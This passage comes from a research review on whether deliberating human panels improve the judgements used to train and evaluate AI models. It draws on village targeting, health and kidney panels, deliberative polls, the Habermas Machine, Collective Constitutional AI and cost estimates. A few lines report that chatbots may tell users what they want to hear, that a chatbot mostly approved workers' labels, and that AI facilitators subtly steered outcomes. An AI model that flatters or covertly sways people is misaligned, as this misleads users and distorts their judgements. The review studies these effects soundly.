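The table adds the researchers' estimated effects to the averages for the formula. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

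| | Formula | Meeting | Meeting, then formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly included or left out, judged by consumption | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Rank correlation with consumption | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Rank correlation with neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Rank correlation with households' ratings of themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Complaints in the comment box, per neighbourhood | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
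| Neighbourhood heads who thought the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |

The formula was slightly more accurate by the government's standard, which was consumption of less than about $2 a day. Most of the extra mistakes at the meetings concerned households close to that line. The meetings found the very poorest about as well as the formula did, and in simulations the choice of method made no significant difference to the poverty rate.

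The meetings were much more accurate than the formula by the residents' own standard. Before any meeting, the researchers had asked people in each neighbourhood to rank some of the other households in confidence, and the meetings' rankings came far closer to these than the formula's did. Residents seem to have defined "poor" by more than consumption. For example, they considered a widow's household poorer than another household with the same consumption, perhaps because it had less capacity to earn. In Coyne's terms, the meetings gave better evidence than the formula about a community's view, but worse evidence about a fact.

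But that doesn't show the discussion improved anything. No neighbourhood used the private rankings to decide who received the money, and averaging them might have produced a similar list without a meeting. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, also found proxy means tests more accurate than community meetings. In the settings they studied, even a survey in which people ranked their peers did better than the meetings.

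### Why did the villagers like the meetings?

Evidence from Indonesia suggests that residents' satisfaction did not come from taking part. In about half of the neighbourhoods with meetings, the local head invited no more than seven people, such as teachers and religious leaders. There, 18% of households reported attending a meeting, compared with 48% where everyone could come, but residents were just as satisfied. Alatas and colleagues conclude that people liked either the resulting list or knowing that someone local had decided. If the same is true of chatbots, users might accept a panel's rule more readily even if they had no part in making it.

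Acceptance was lower when officials checked the meeting's work. Where neighbourhoods combined a meeting with the formula, the neighbourhood heads were more satisfied than with the formula alone, but ordinary residents were not. These residents had heard at the start that officials would check the lowest-ranked households. A developer who convenes a panel and then checks its verdicts may likewise lose much of the goodwill the panel was meant to bring.

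The smaller, private meetings of leaders made no more mistakes than the open ones, even though the leaders could have favoured their friends. At the open meetings, leaders and their relatives were about seven percentage points less likely to receive money than under the formula, whatever their income. Those present had to face their neighbours afterwards, and officials posted the list in public places such as mosques and food stalls, next to a box for complaints. This accountability was mild, because the neighbours couldn't dismiss anyone, but it may have made leaders wary of appearing to help themselves, much as the allocators in earlier experiments wanted to look impartial.

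The meetings lasted an hour and 40 minutes on average, and the quality of decisions seems to have declined as they went on. Because the facilitators drew the names in random order, the researchers could compare early decisions with late ones. Where the meeting's ranking was final, the first household discussed was 5.6 percentage points less likely to be misclassified than the last, although this result narrowly misses statistical significance. Households discussed late were also more likely to be listed as recipients. A panel that discusses dozens of comparisons in one sitting could tire in the same way, so a developer should randomise the order and check whether later verdicts are less accurate.

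A payment of $3 gives people little reason to manipulate a meeting. In *Community Targeting at Scale*, Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues (2025) therefore studied two larger programmes and found broadly similar results. One offered families almost $1,000 over six years. Households chosen at meetings consumed about 10% more than those chosen using the formula, compared with 6% more in the original study, and residents again preferred the meetings.

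The other programme began during the COVID-19 pandemic. Village governments ran the selection without outside facilitators, and more than eight million households received aid. Households with twice the consumption had 38% lower odds of being chosen, compared with 59% lower in the original study. Sumarto and colleagues note that the programme excluded people who already received other aid, and so left out many of the poorest. These results make it less likely that the original findings depended on small payments or careful supervision, but they don't separate the effect of talking from that of local knowledge.

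### Health gained or equal access?

Health systems face the same choice as the parents of Ana and Ben. Suppose a budget can pay either for a treatment that adds ten healthy years to one patient's life or for one that adds two healthy years to each of three patients' lives. The first produces more health in total, but the second helps more people.

People who join public panels on such questions already disagree about them. In 2017, 24 Dutch citizens spent three weekends discussing eight cases in which public funds might pay for a treatment. Reckers-Droog, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *How does participating in a deliberative citizens panel on healthcare priority setting*, identified three viewpoints among them before the discussions began. Some saw health care as a right and thought need alone should set priorities. Others accepted that resources are scarce and stressed how much health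 a treatment would add. A third group emphasised helping people in need but favoured the young.

*The Dutch Citizen Forum on Public Reimbursement of Healthcare* reports interviews with eight of these people before and after the panel. They took up new arguments and revised or refined their own, which suggests that they learned from one another. But eight people are too few to show which way a larger group would move. There was also no comparison group, so some of the change might have come from the evidence they received rather than the discussion.

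*Effect of discussion and deliberation on the public's views of priority setting in health care* found a clearer change among 60 randomly chosen patients in North Yorkshire, England. They met in groups of five to seven and completed a questionnaire at the start of the first meeting and another at the end of the second. About half initially wanted to give lower priority to smokers, heavy drinkers and users of illegal drugs, but many no longer did after the discussions.

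This was a move towards equal access, but it did not necessarily mean giving up the largest total health gain. Some people may have wanted to put smokers last because they thought smokers would benefit less from treatment, and others because they blamed smokers for their illness. Only the first group accepted a smaller total gain when they changed their minds. The study also had no comparison group, so some patients might have softened their views just by thinking about the question between meetings.

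Citizens' juries on access to weight-loss surgery had a comparison group. Jurors came to give more priority to patients who also had other illnesses, while people outside the juries came to give them less. But the juries had little effect on which considerations people thought relevant. Giving priority to sicker patients is a different aim from equal access or the largest total benefit, although the sickest patients sometimes have the most to gain.

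The health panels therefore offer some evidence of a shift towards prioritising equal access or need, but none of a general shift towards prioritising total health. The studies measured what people said about priorities, not whether anyone became healthier or gained access to care. Panel members also didn't have to justify their views to the patients whose treatment they discussed, although the Yorkshire members were patients themselves.

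The patients in Yorkshire also became more doubtful about how far their own views should determine priorities, and more sympathetic to the managers who had to set them. This complicates the case for treating raters as having authority, because a panel that has discussed a hard question thoroughly may decide that someone else should answer it.

### Who should get the next kidney?

The United States has had to settle this trade-off in a binding rule. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets national policy for donated organs, spent about a decade redesigning its system for kidneys. Transplant specialists and patients took part through committees, public forums and written comments.

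The old system relied heavily on waiting time. One early proposal would have given much more weight to the number of years a transplant was likely to add to each candidate's life. Suppose a kidney would give a 30-year-old 15 extra years and a 65-year-old five. Giving it to the younger person adds more years, but if the network always followed that rule, older patients might wait indefinitely. A later proposal would have matched most kidneys to candidates close to the donor's age. The network dropped it after concerns that it would break age discrimination law.

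The policy that took effect in December 2014 combined the two aims. It gave the 20% of candidates with the longest expected survival priority for the 20% of kidneys likely to last longest. For most other kidneys, waiting time remained central. The network also began to count that time from the start of dialysis, even for patients who had joined the waiting list much later, which helped people whose doctors had been slow to refer them.

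Like the groups that chose a guaranteed minimum income, the network pursued a larger total only within limits. But the law, expert advice and public objections all influenced the result, so nobody can say how much of it came from deliberation. The network answered to the federal health department, not directly to patients, who could object to a proposal but couldn't vote it down. No one compared participants' private views before and after the process. The case shows that a long public process can end in a detailed compromise between principles. A panel that writes guidelines for raters could similarly specify when to favour the larger total and when to favour equal shares.

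### Do people change places, or just move together?

In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of people answer a survey, receive balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question experts, and then answer the same survey again. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analysed two deliberative polls run online with Meta. The first, in 2022, was about harassment and safety in virtual worlds and involved 6,342 people from 32 countries. The second, in 2023, was about generative AI and involved 1,529 people from four countries. Another 6,101 people for the first poll and 1,094 for the second, chosen at random, answered the survey both times but did not deliberate.

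The researchers wanted to know whether people had reconsidered their views or had merely moved in the same direction as everyone else. They used a statistic called Kendall's τ (tau), which compares every possible pair of participants:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Suppose four people score a proposal 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of ten, and after a discussion they score it 4, 5, 6 and 7. The scores are closer together, but all six pairs of people keep their order, so τ is 1. If they instead score it 6, 4, 7 and 5 after the discussion, the spread is the same, but three pairs keep their order and three reverse it, so τ is 0. Goyal and colleagues call this reshuffling "opinion mixing". A measure of spread alone can't distinguish the two outcomes.

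| | 2022: deliberated | 2022: surveys only | 2023: deliberated | 2023: surveys only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical τ (median across questions) | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Share of pairs in the same order | 62% | 65% | 66% | 69% |
| Questions on which opinions became more spread out | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |

The second row converts τ into a percentage with the formula (1 + τ)/2. Deliberation increased mixing on 69 of 71 questions in the first poll and 41 of 44 in the second, so the effect is very consistent, but it is small. About a third of pairs changed order even among people who never deliberated, whereas random answers would reverse about half. Anyone who looked only at the deliberators would greatly overestimate how much discussion changed their minds.

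Goyal and colleagues take the extra mixing as a sign that people had engaged with the arguments. It could also mean that people answered less consistently, since random answers lower τ too. The researchers found that people with extreme opinions moved towards the average slightly more often if they had deliberated, but random answers would also produce that pattern.

A third event offers better evidence that people responded to what they heard. In 2021, 617 people from 38 American colleges and other post-secondary institutions discussed political and economic reforms in 116 groups. An AI model scored 6,232 statements as opposing the proposal being discussed (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). When a group's average score was one point higher, its members' opinions shifted 1.6 points more in favour of the proposal, on a scale from 0 to 10. Among people who had said nothing about the proposal,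 the difference was 1.2 points. The link was stronger in groups whose members supported their points with examples or anecdotes, but offering new ideas made no detectable difference.

This event had no comparison group, and the briefing materials might have influenced both what people said and how their opinions changed. Vivid anecdotes can also persuade people of things that aren't true. The polls measured changes in private opinion, but not whether the new opinions were more accurate, more efficient or fairer. Participants answered the surveys individually and didn't have to defend their answers, so they had less reason to conform than villagers who ranked their neighbours in public.

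A developer could calculate τ for a panel of raters who score responses before and after discussion, and compare it with τ for raters who score the same responses twice without talking. If the panel's scores move closer together while its members stay in the same order, they may simply have drifted towards the middle. If the order changes more than in the comparison group, some members have probably reconsidered, but the developer would need test cases with known answers to tell whether they were right to.

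## Have deliberating groups been used to train AI models, and did it help?

Several developers have used groups of people to train or test AI models, but in the main projects those people rarely talked to one another. Most voted, rated or wrote alone, and software combined the results. The closest thing to a deliberating panel is a system in which an AI model relays reasons between people who never meet. It helps groups agree, but that doesn't show that discussion produces better training data for chatbots. Nobody on these projects compared a reward model trained on panels' judgements with one trained on judgements from the same raters working alone.

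### Writing a statement that a whole group can accept

Bakker and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained an AI model to write statements that people with different opinions could endorse. They recruited people online in groups of four or five and asked them political questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. Each member had five minutes to write an opinion alone. The model then drafted statements based on the members' opinions, and each member privately rated how much they agreed with each statement and how good it was.

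The researchers used these ratings to train the model to imitate highly rated statements, and to train a reward model to predict how much members would approve of a new statement. The finished system drafts 16 statements and keeps the one with the highest predicted approval across the group. More than 70% of the time, participants preferred its statements to those from models that had only been given instructions. It also did better than a version that didn't choose among drafts, so predicting people's ratings evidently helped.

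In one test, the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions. Those members were more likely to reject the resulting statement, which suggests that people weren't simply accepting something too bland to object to.

Participants rated every statement twice in the same sitting. About a third of the participants (496 of 1,524 in the training data) were so inconsistent that Bakker and colleagues excluded their ratings.

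### Adding criticism

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, added a stage in which people criticise the group's statement. They named their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. Their experiments at Google DeepMind involved 5,734 people in the UK. A typical group of five spent about 15 minutes on each question:

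1. Each member privately writes an opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 group statements. A reward model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The system repeats this step to produce several statements.
3. The members rate and rank those statements, and the same voting rule picks the group's favourite.
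4. Each member privately writes a criticism of the favourite. The system uses the criticisms, along with the original opinions, to write revised statements.
5. The members rank the revised statements, then choose between the new favourite and the old one.

The reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula but also takes as input what a particular member has written, so it can score the same statement highly for one person and poorly for another. Consistent disagreement between members therefore doesn't have to count as noise.

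The two systems also combine people's views differently. Suppose a group of five must choose between two statements about the tuition hours. The first says that Ana and Ben should always get equal hours, and the second says that they should unless their families agree otherwise. On a seven-point scale, three members rate the first statement 6 and the second 5, while the other two rate the first 2 and the second 5. A system that adds up approval would choose the second statement, which has a total of 25 compared with 22 for the first. The Habermas Machine instead uses the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares statements in pairs, so it would choose the first statement, which three of the five members prefer.

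### Did it do better than a human mediator?

Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and making one member of each the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and chose the machine's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for their greater length. But the mediators weren't professionals, and experienced ones might have done better.

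Another 155 people, who had not been in the groups, judged the machine's statements to be clearer and more informative. According to the article's opening summary, outside judges also found them fairer, but the detailed results show no significant difference in whether the statements summarised opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

This comparison left out the criticism stage, which the researchers tested separately. Members preferred the revised statement to the first winning statement 64–68% of the time. They might have favoured it just because it came later and they had worked on it. The researchers therefore had another 245 people write criticisms and then rank statements from two versions of the system, only one of which was given their criticisms. People still favoured the statements from that version.

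That is good evidence that people's reasons improved the statements, at least in the group's judgement, but it doesn't show that the statements were more accurate. The system can't check facts, so if members' opinions are ill-informed, the statement may be too.

### Did people change their minds?

Participants rated their own position on each question before and after the session. To measure agreement, the researchers subtracted the percentage on one side of a question from the percentage on the other. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60.

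Agreement rose by about eight points on average. When one person in a three-to-two group switches from the minority to the majority, agreement rises by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In the first of the three main sets of groups, the share of groups with all members on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions but saw no group statement, and their agreement didn't change. Tessler and colleagues conclude that mediation, rather than exposure to other views, brought people together. The comparison is imperfect because the 372 people also wrote no criticisms, so they had less reason to think about the question again. But groups with a human mediator wrote no criticisms either, and their views converged in the rounds where they preferred the mediator's statement. The researchers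 hadn't planned that analysis, but it suggests that a well-written summary may persuade people more than the separate opinions it draws on.

None of these groups had a normal conversation. The people who read one another's opinions couldn't reply or ask questions, so the result doesn't show that an AI mediator works better than a live discussion. The second rating came straight after the session, so it doesn't show whether the changes lasted, and many of the changes in Lyon did not.

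Minority views had some influence on the statements. The researchers used a language model to place each opinion and statement on a line between the two sides. On average, 29% of a group's members were in the minority, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 in the revised one. People still moved towards the majority more often than away from it, with the majority growing in 29–32% of discussions, depending on the set of groups, and the minority in 20–26%.

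The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. On five of nine questions, opinions in different groups tended to move the same way. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit didn't change. A slant in the AI's statements didn't seem to explain the shifts, but the assembly had no comparison group.

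One limitation of this method for AI training is that a popular statement may leave the disagreement unresolved. Tessler and colleagues point out that people may endorse a statement because it describes their differences fairly. Such a statement could help a chatbot explain to the parent why people disagree about Ana and Ben, but it would be less helpful to the developer in deciding which of two responses to rank first.

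### Rules from the public

Anthropic used public input to train a chatbot in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023). About 1,000 Americans helped to choose the written principles that an AI model applies when it judges responses. Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, and used Polis, a website that gathers opinions from large groups. Participants could vote on proposed principles or add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 each.

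Anthropic describes this as online deliberation, but its account mentions no way for participants to reply to one another. Someone who disliked a rule could vote against it or propose a different one, but couldn't ask its author what it meant or explain what was wrong with it.

The organisers did much of the work that a panel might have done. They removed irrelevant, unclear and duplicate statements, which left 275, then merged similar ones and rewrote them as instructions for the AI model. For example, three statements about racism and sexism became one principle. Anthropic acknowledges that many of these decisions were subjective.

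Polis also sorted participants into two groups with different opinions, and Anthropic kept only the statements that had enough support in both. One discarded statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Filtering statements this way is a sensible way to find rules that most people accept, but it removes the disputes that developers most need help with, since a chatbot will still have to answer questions about them.

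Anthropic then trained two small models in the same way, one on the public's principles and one on its own. They did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. In a standard test, the model trained on the public's principles showed less stereotyping on all nine social dimensions, including disability and physical appearance. Anthropic calls the difference clear but small.

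Only the principles differed, so they must have caused the improvement, but the public process may not have been necessary. The public's principles put more emphasis on accessibility, which may explain the large improvement on disability, and a single employee could have added the same emphasis. To test the effect of discussion, Anthropic would have needed a third model, trained on principles from people who had talked to one another first.

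### Reasons that other raters never see

OpenAI's CoVal dataset records why raters prefer a response. About 1,000 people from 19 countries each saw up to 20 requests on sensitive subjects and ranked four chatbot responses to each request (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, *CoVal*, 2026). They then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own.

The raters worked alone, and nobody else saw the criteria they added. This affects how much a good idea can count. To score a response, the researchers add up the contributions of all the criteria it meets:

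Contribution = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

Suppose a rater suggests the criterion that the chatbot should ask whether Ben is about to fail, and rates it 8. It contributes 8, because she is the only person who rated it. A ready-made criterion that 16 people rated 8 on average contributes 16, because the average is multiplied by the fourth root of 16, which is 2. Her suggestion counts half as much only because nobody else saw it. Perhaps all the others would have agreed with her, and in a panel they could have said so.

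The criteria often conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is to explain the Islamic context. The researchers released the full set of criteria and a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per request. A language model did much of the merging and people reviewed the results, so the raters had no chance to work out a compromise themselves.

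In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new responses to 140 of the requests. They preferred the response with the higher CoVal score a little over 60% of the time. The scores put about three quarters of the pairs in the same order as the crowd's average ranking, which is less noisy than individual rankings. So the criteria capture part of what people want, but the study doesn't show whether raters would have written better criteria after a discussion.

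Hitzig and colleagues used the scores to compare existing models, not to train new ones. But OpenAI has used input from more than 1,000 people to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. After an internal review, the company adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. In Coyne's terms, the participants gave evidence about people's views but had no authority over the result.

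### Reflection without a panel

A developer could also help raters think more carefully without having them talk to one another. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) had people discuss their judgements with a language model. In their first study, 21 people judged whether a character in a simple computer game was behaving respectfully as it picked apples near other characters' orchards. In the second, nine people decided whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident.

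Each person first explained their view of a few examples. The language model then guessed which features the person was paying attention to and suggested others to consider. The person said whether these mattered and why, and could revise their earlier answers. Finally, the model asked about the example it was least sure of. A language model given the whole conversation then acted as that person's reward model and predicted how they would judge new cases.

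The researchers compared this with a version that had the person's examples and explanations but not the reflective dialogue. They also trained simple neural networks on up to 30 of each person's judgements:

| What the prediction used | Respectful behaviour | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| A few examples, with explanations | 59% correct | 53% correct |
| The same, with the reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
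| 30 judgements from that person | 59% | 79% |
| 30 judgements from every participant | 48% | 77% |

The figures in the first column give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50%. The dialogue improved predictions by 9 percentage points in the first study and 12 in the second, although the second result is much less certain because so few people took part.

The improvement in prediction shows that the dialogue contained useful information about each person, but it doesn't quite show that reflection improved their judgements. Participants judged the test cases after the dialogue, which had led some of them to change their idea of respect, so a model given the dialogue would naturally predict those judgements more accurately. The study had no group that judged the same cases without reflecting first.

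The dialogue was also slow. In the driverless car study it took about 18 minutes, while judging 50 cases took about 12. At that rate, the 30 judgements behind the 79% result would have taken about seven minutes. In the other study, the dialogue took 16 minutes and 30 judgements took about eight, but the dialogue gave better predictions. Talking through a judgement seems most useful when people mean different things by the same word, as they did with "respectful".

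The last row of the table shows a risk of combining everyone's views. Participants agreed less about respect than about the driverless car, and a network trained on everyone's judgements predicted what any one person would call respectful no better than chance. A panel might have settled on a shared definition, but its verdict could also have hidden these differences.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, tried another way to prompt reflection. Their system shows people the choices behind an answer, such as how to interpret the question and what to value, and how a different choice would change the answer. Some of the 15 participants used it to revise their instructions for how a chatbot should handle a controversial or risky request. Participants said it helped them understand the alternatives, but the study was too small to show whether their instructions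 would produce a better chatbot.

### Deliberation as a yardstick

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls, in which people discussed the issues with one another, to judge how chatbots influence people, not to train a model. Its premise is that a change of opinion is less worrying if people would also have changed their minds that way after receiving balanced information and having a fair discussion.

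Researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls, including the US part of Meta's 2023 poll on generative AI. They recruited 4,088 other Americans and assigned each person one of six chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed some of the proposals with their chatbot, and the rest talked to it about travel. The conversations about the proposals lasted ten minutes on average.

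Opinions on both the political questions and the questions about AI tended to move in the same direction as they had in the polls. The researchers found no such pattern among people who had talked to a chatbot about travel, so using a chatbot was not enough to explain it. The six chatbots had very similar effects.

But the chatbots didn't bring people closer together. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the polls, but was almost unchanged after the chatbot conversations. Opinions overall became slightly more spread out after those conversations, although the difference from the travel group wasn't statistically significant. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, whereas a person with opposing views would challenge them.

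If a developer replaces panel members with a chatbot, raters who favour the equal split might hear much the same arguments, and even move the same way on average, without facing anyone who really disagrees. Two raters who started on opposite sides could then finish as far apart as before.

Hewitt and colleagues also advise against training chatbots to reproduce the polls' results. A chatbot could move opinions in the same direction by quite different means, and the polls may be out of date or mistaken. A chatbot might also rightly move people's opinions the other way by giving them accurate information that the poll's participants never had. Training that rewarded only agreement with the poll would penalise the chatbot for doing so.

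## What does a panel cost, and when is it worth using?

Discussing a case takes about twelve times as much rater time as judging it alone, by the highest reported figure. A developer can reduce this time by having raters discuss fewer cases, discuss rules instead of cases, or exchange reasons without meeting.

### Twelve solo labels for one discussed label

Khadar and colleagues report that participants in the experiment by Schaekermann and colleagues spent up to four hours labelling and discussing ten items, or up to 24 minutes per person per item. If a rater working alone needs two minutes per item, each participant could have labelled up to 12 items alone in the time spent on one discussed item.

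The size of the group doesn't affect this ratio. Five people would spend a combined 120 minutes on one discussed comparison, and could record 60 labels in that time if they worked alone. At $1 per solo label, the low end of Lambert's range, the discussion would cost $60 and five separate votes would cost $5.

Workers spent less than four hours talking. Schaekermann and colleagues ran their experiment in four stages that started an hour apart, with breaks in between, and workers with fewer than ten disputed cases spent part of the time on ordinary labelling. In the live chats run by Chen and colleagues, a discussion took only 225 seconds of each worker's time. The table shows how many solo labels cost as much as one discussed label. The last column assumes that people judge the case alone, then chat for 225 seconds without waiting for a partner.

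| Time for one solo label | Discussion at 24 minutes per person | Discussion with a 225-second chat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 24 | 4.8 |
| 2 minutes | 12 | 2.9 |
| 5 minutes | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 minutes | 2.4 | 1.4 |

Comparing two long chatbot answers may well take more than two minutes, which lowers the ratio, but discussing them may also take longer.

Whether the discussion is worthwhile depends on what else the raters could do with the time. More votes on the same comparison may add little. If the correlation between raters' errors is 0.3, five votes are worth 2.3 independent ones, and 60 votes are worth only 3.2. Using those 60 votes to collect five on each of twelve different comparisons is a stronger alternative to discussion.

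### Sending only the disputed cases to a panel

If a share d of comparisons goes to a panel and each of these costs twelve times as much, the average cost per comparison, relative to solo labelling, is:

Average cost = (1 − d) + 12d = 1 + 11d

The result depends heavily on what counts as disputed. Suppose five raters judge each comparison, any two of them agree 76% of the time, as OpenAI's raters did, and every comparison is equally contentious. About 53% of comparisons would then have at least one dissenter. Discussing all of these would raise the average cost to 6.8 times that of solo labelling, while discussing only the 14% that split three to two would raise it to 2.6 times.

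AI models can help find the difficult cases before any person sees them. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that different language models labelled alike, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. Since an AI judgement costs less than a cent, asking six models would cost less than six cents per comparison.

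He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used six models from different companies to find difficult cases in transcripts of maths tutoring. Each model assigned one of 30 labels, such as "giving a hint", to what a tutor had said. The researchers measured disagreement by:

D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

n is the number of models, p is the share of models that chose a particular label, and the sum runs over all the labels chosen. D is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when they all choose different labels. If six models are split between two labels, a five-to-one split gives 0.25 and an even split gives 0.39.

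Models can agree and still be wrong. Using the experts' first set of guidelines, the models scored only 0.66 on the ten labels that caused the least disagreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 0.30 on the ten that caused the most. A developer would still need to send some undisputed cases to people.

Sending disputed cases to a panel also gives raters a reason to hide disagreement, because a dissenting vote brings more work. Schaekermann and colleagues dealt with this by giving every rater the same number of tasks in the later stages, whether or not they had dissented. Khadar and colleagues add that raters with unusual views would face more discussions and earn less per item, so developers should pay for the extra time or choose raters for discussion at random.

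Some disputed cases need more information rather than discussion. Chen and Zhang separated items that individual raters were unsure about from items that raters were sure about but disagreed on. Adding context, such as the comment being answered, to the most uncertain tenth of items reduced raters' uncertainty by 21.4% in the word task and 25.7% in the toxicity task. Adding context to every item slightly increased disagreement. In a simulation, matching the remedy to the problem reduced both uncertainty and disagreement for the items that received one, but the improvement across the whole dataset was not statistically significant.

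### Discussing rules instead of cases

The time a panel spends writing a guideline can be divided among all the labels that use it. If five raters spend two hours each on a guideline, they spend 600 minutes in total. Over 2,000 solo labels, that adds 0.3 minutes per label, or 15% to a two-minute judgement.

The tutoring project suggests that written reasons can sometimes do this job without a meeting. For six months, two experienced educators had labelled transcripts, met weekly to settle their disagreements and revised their guidelines. Each estimated that the project had taken about 300 hours. The researchers then returned to the first version of the guidelines and asked each expert to label 60 cases alone, mostly ones on which the AI models had disagreed, and to explain every choice. This took each expert just under three hours. A language model then used the explanations to rewrite the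 guidelines.

The researchers had the six AI models apply each version to 4,032 statements that the experts had already labelled. The models matched the experts' labels 53.4% of the time with the first version, 57.8% with the version from the six months of meetings and 64.9% with the version based on the written explanations. Asking the experts to check and edit an AI model's proposed revisions brought almost no improvement.

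This result suggests that panels should record their reasons on difficult cases and not spend all their time editing the wording of rules. It doesn't show that three hours of solo work can replace six months of discussion, because the experts wrote their explanations after the meetings had ended and could draw on what they had learned there. The 300 hours also included labelling thousands of statements. And AI models applied the guidelines, so human raters might have found the version from the meetings easier to use.

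### Exchanging reasons without meeting

Live discussion requires people to be available at the same time. Schaekermann and colleagues emailed reminders before each stage, gave workers three minutes to join and paid a bonus to those who completed all four stages. Stored arguments avoid these problems. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, reading a stored argument raised accuracy less than live chat did, but it was so much quicker that the gain in accuracy per minute was about 29 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for live chat. The figure for stored arguments leaves out the time spent writing them, although several raters can read the same argument. It would therefore make sense to try stored arguments first and keep live discussion for cases that remain disputed.

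Khadar and colleagues replaced the human partner with a chatbot, which also lets raters work at any time. The chatbot was Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model that is now several generations old. Each of 133 online workers in the United States labelled one product review for sarcasm and one factual sentence, then explained each label to the chatbot. It asked which parts of the text supported the label and whether another reading was possible, then either questioned the worker further or accepted the reasoning. Workers had to reply at least twice about each item before relabelling it. The labelling and discussion took an average of 7.7 minutes per item, about a third of the 24-minute figure.

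The gain of about 11 percentage points on the factual sentences can't be fairly compared with the gain from human discussion, and it may be weak evidence that the workers reasoned better. The right answer was "no" in 45 of the 71 judgements, so someone who always answered "no" would have been right 63.4% of the time. After the dialogue, mistaken "yes" answers fell from 25 to 16 and correct ones from 18 to 17, so the net gain came entirely from workers moving towards "no". Khadar and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes wrongly told workers that a sentence had to state the relationship outright, which would have pushed them towards "no" whether or not that was the right answer.

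Workers also became much more confident in their labels, whereas in the human discussions the share of "very sure" answers barely changed (65.7% to 66.4%). The model's most common type of message approved the worker's label, which may explain some of the added confidence. A developer therefore shouldn't give these workers' votes more weight just because they feel surer.

### Can AI models hold the discussion themselves?

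Having AI models debate instead of people would be cheaper still. In a study by He and colleagues, two copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, debated 336 statements on which the study's two experts had first disagreed and later reached a consensus. Each copy started with one expert's original label, with up to ten rounds of debate per statement. The copies reached the experts' consensus in 52.1% of cases. When the researchers also gave each copy a personality based on its expert's doctoral thesis, the figure was 47.6%.

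If the experts always settled on one of their two original labels, a coin toss between those labels would match their consensus half the time. Some debates never reached a decision, and the researchers counted these as wrong, which lowered the match rate. When the copies without personalities did reach a decision, they matched the experts in about 59% of cases (175 of 298).

The copies did much worse when they had to choose their own starting labels. They disagreed on 110 of 825 statements, and their debates produced the experts' label for only 21.8% of those 110. Newer models might do better, but a developer would have to test them against real panels' verdicts before relying on their debates.

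An AI model can also facilitate a discussion between people. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, tested two kinds of AI facilitator with groups of three. Each group discussed a policy, negotiated over real money and tried to agree on a charity. In 432 conversations, the facilitator followed instructions the researchers had written for each task. In another 462, it followed a single set of 53 rules a language model had developed from the earlier conversations.

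The second facilitator wrote 29% fewer words than the first, and participants reported less friction with it (1.42 compared with 1.60 on a five-point scale). But groups were no more likely to agree on a charity, doing so in 83.8% of cases compared with 88.2% for the first facilitator, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two facilitators were tested in separate studies, neither of which included groups without a facilitator or measured whether the decisions were good.

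Liu and colleagues also describe earlier research in which AI facilitators rarely increased consensus and subtly influenced the outcome, yet people liked having them. A facilitator may therefore make panel work more pleasant, but there is not yet reason to expect it to produce better labels. Discussion with a facilitator was also not cheap. Each person received $15 for about an hour, which covered three tasks and the surveys, so each task cost roughly $15 per group.

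### What is lost without another person?

A human partner can bring knowledge that the rater lacks and the guidelines don't include, as a teacher could in the tuition case. Khadar and colleagues instructed their model not to add outside facts. Relaxing that rule would let the model contribute more, but also let it mislead people.

A model is also less likely to offer an unusual view. Khadar and colleagues warn that language models favour views common in their training data, so a rater in the minority may hear the majority's arguments again instead of hearing from someone who shares or can explain a neglected view. Telling the model to play different people may not solve this. In the tutoring project, one model given different personalities produced more similar labels than different models given the same personality. Using models from several companies would probably provide more variety.

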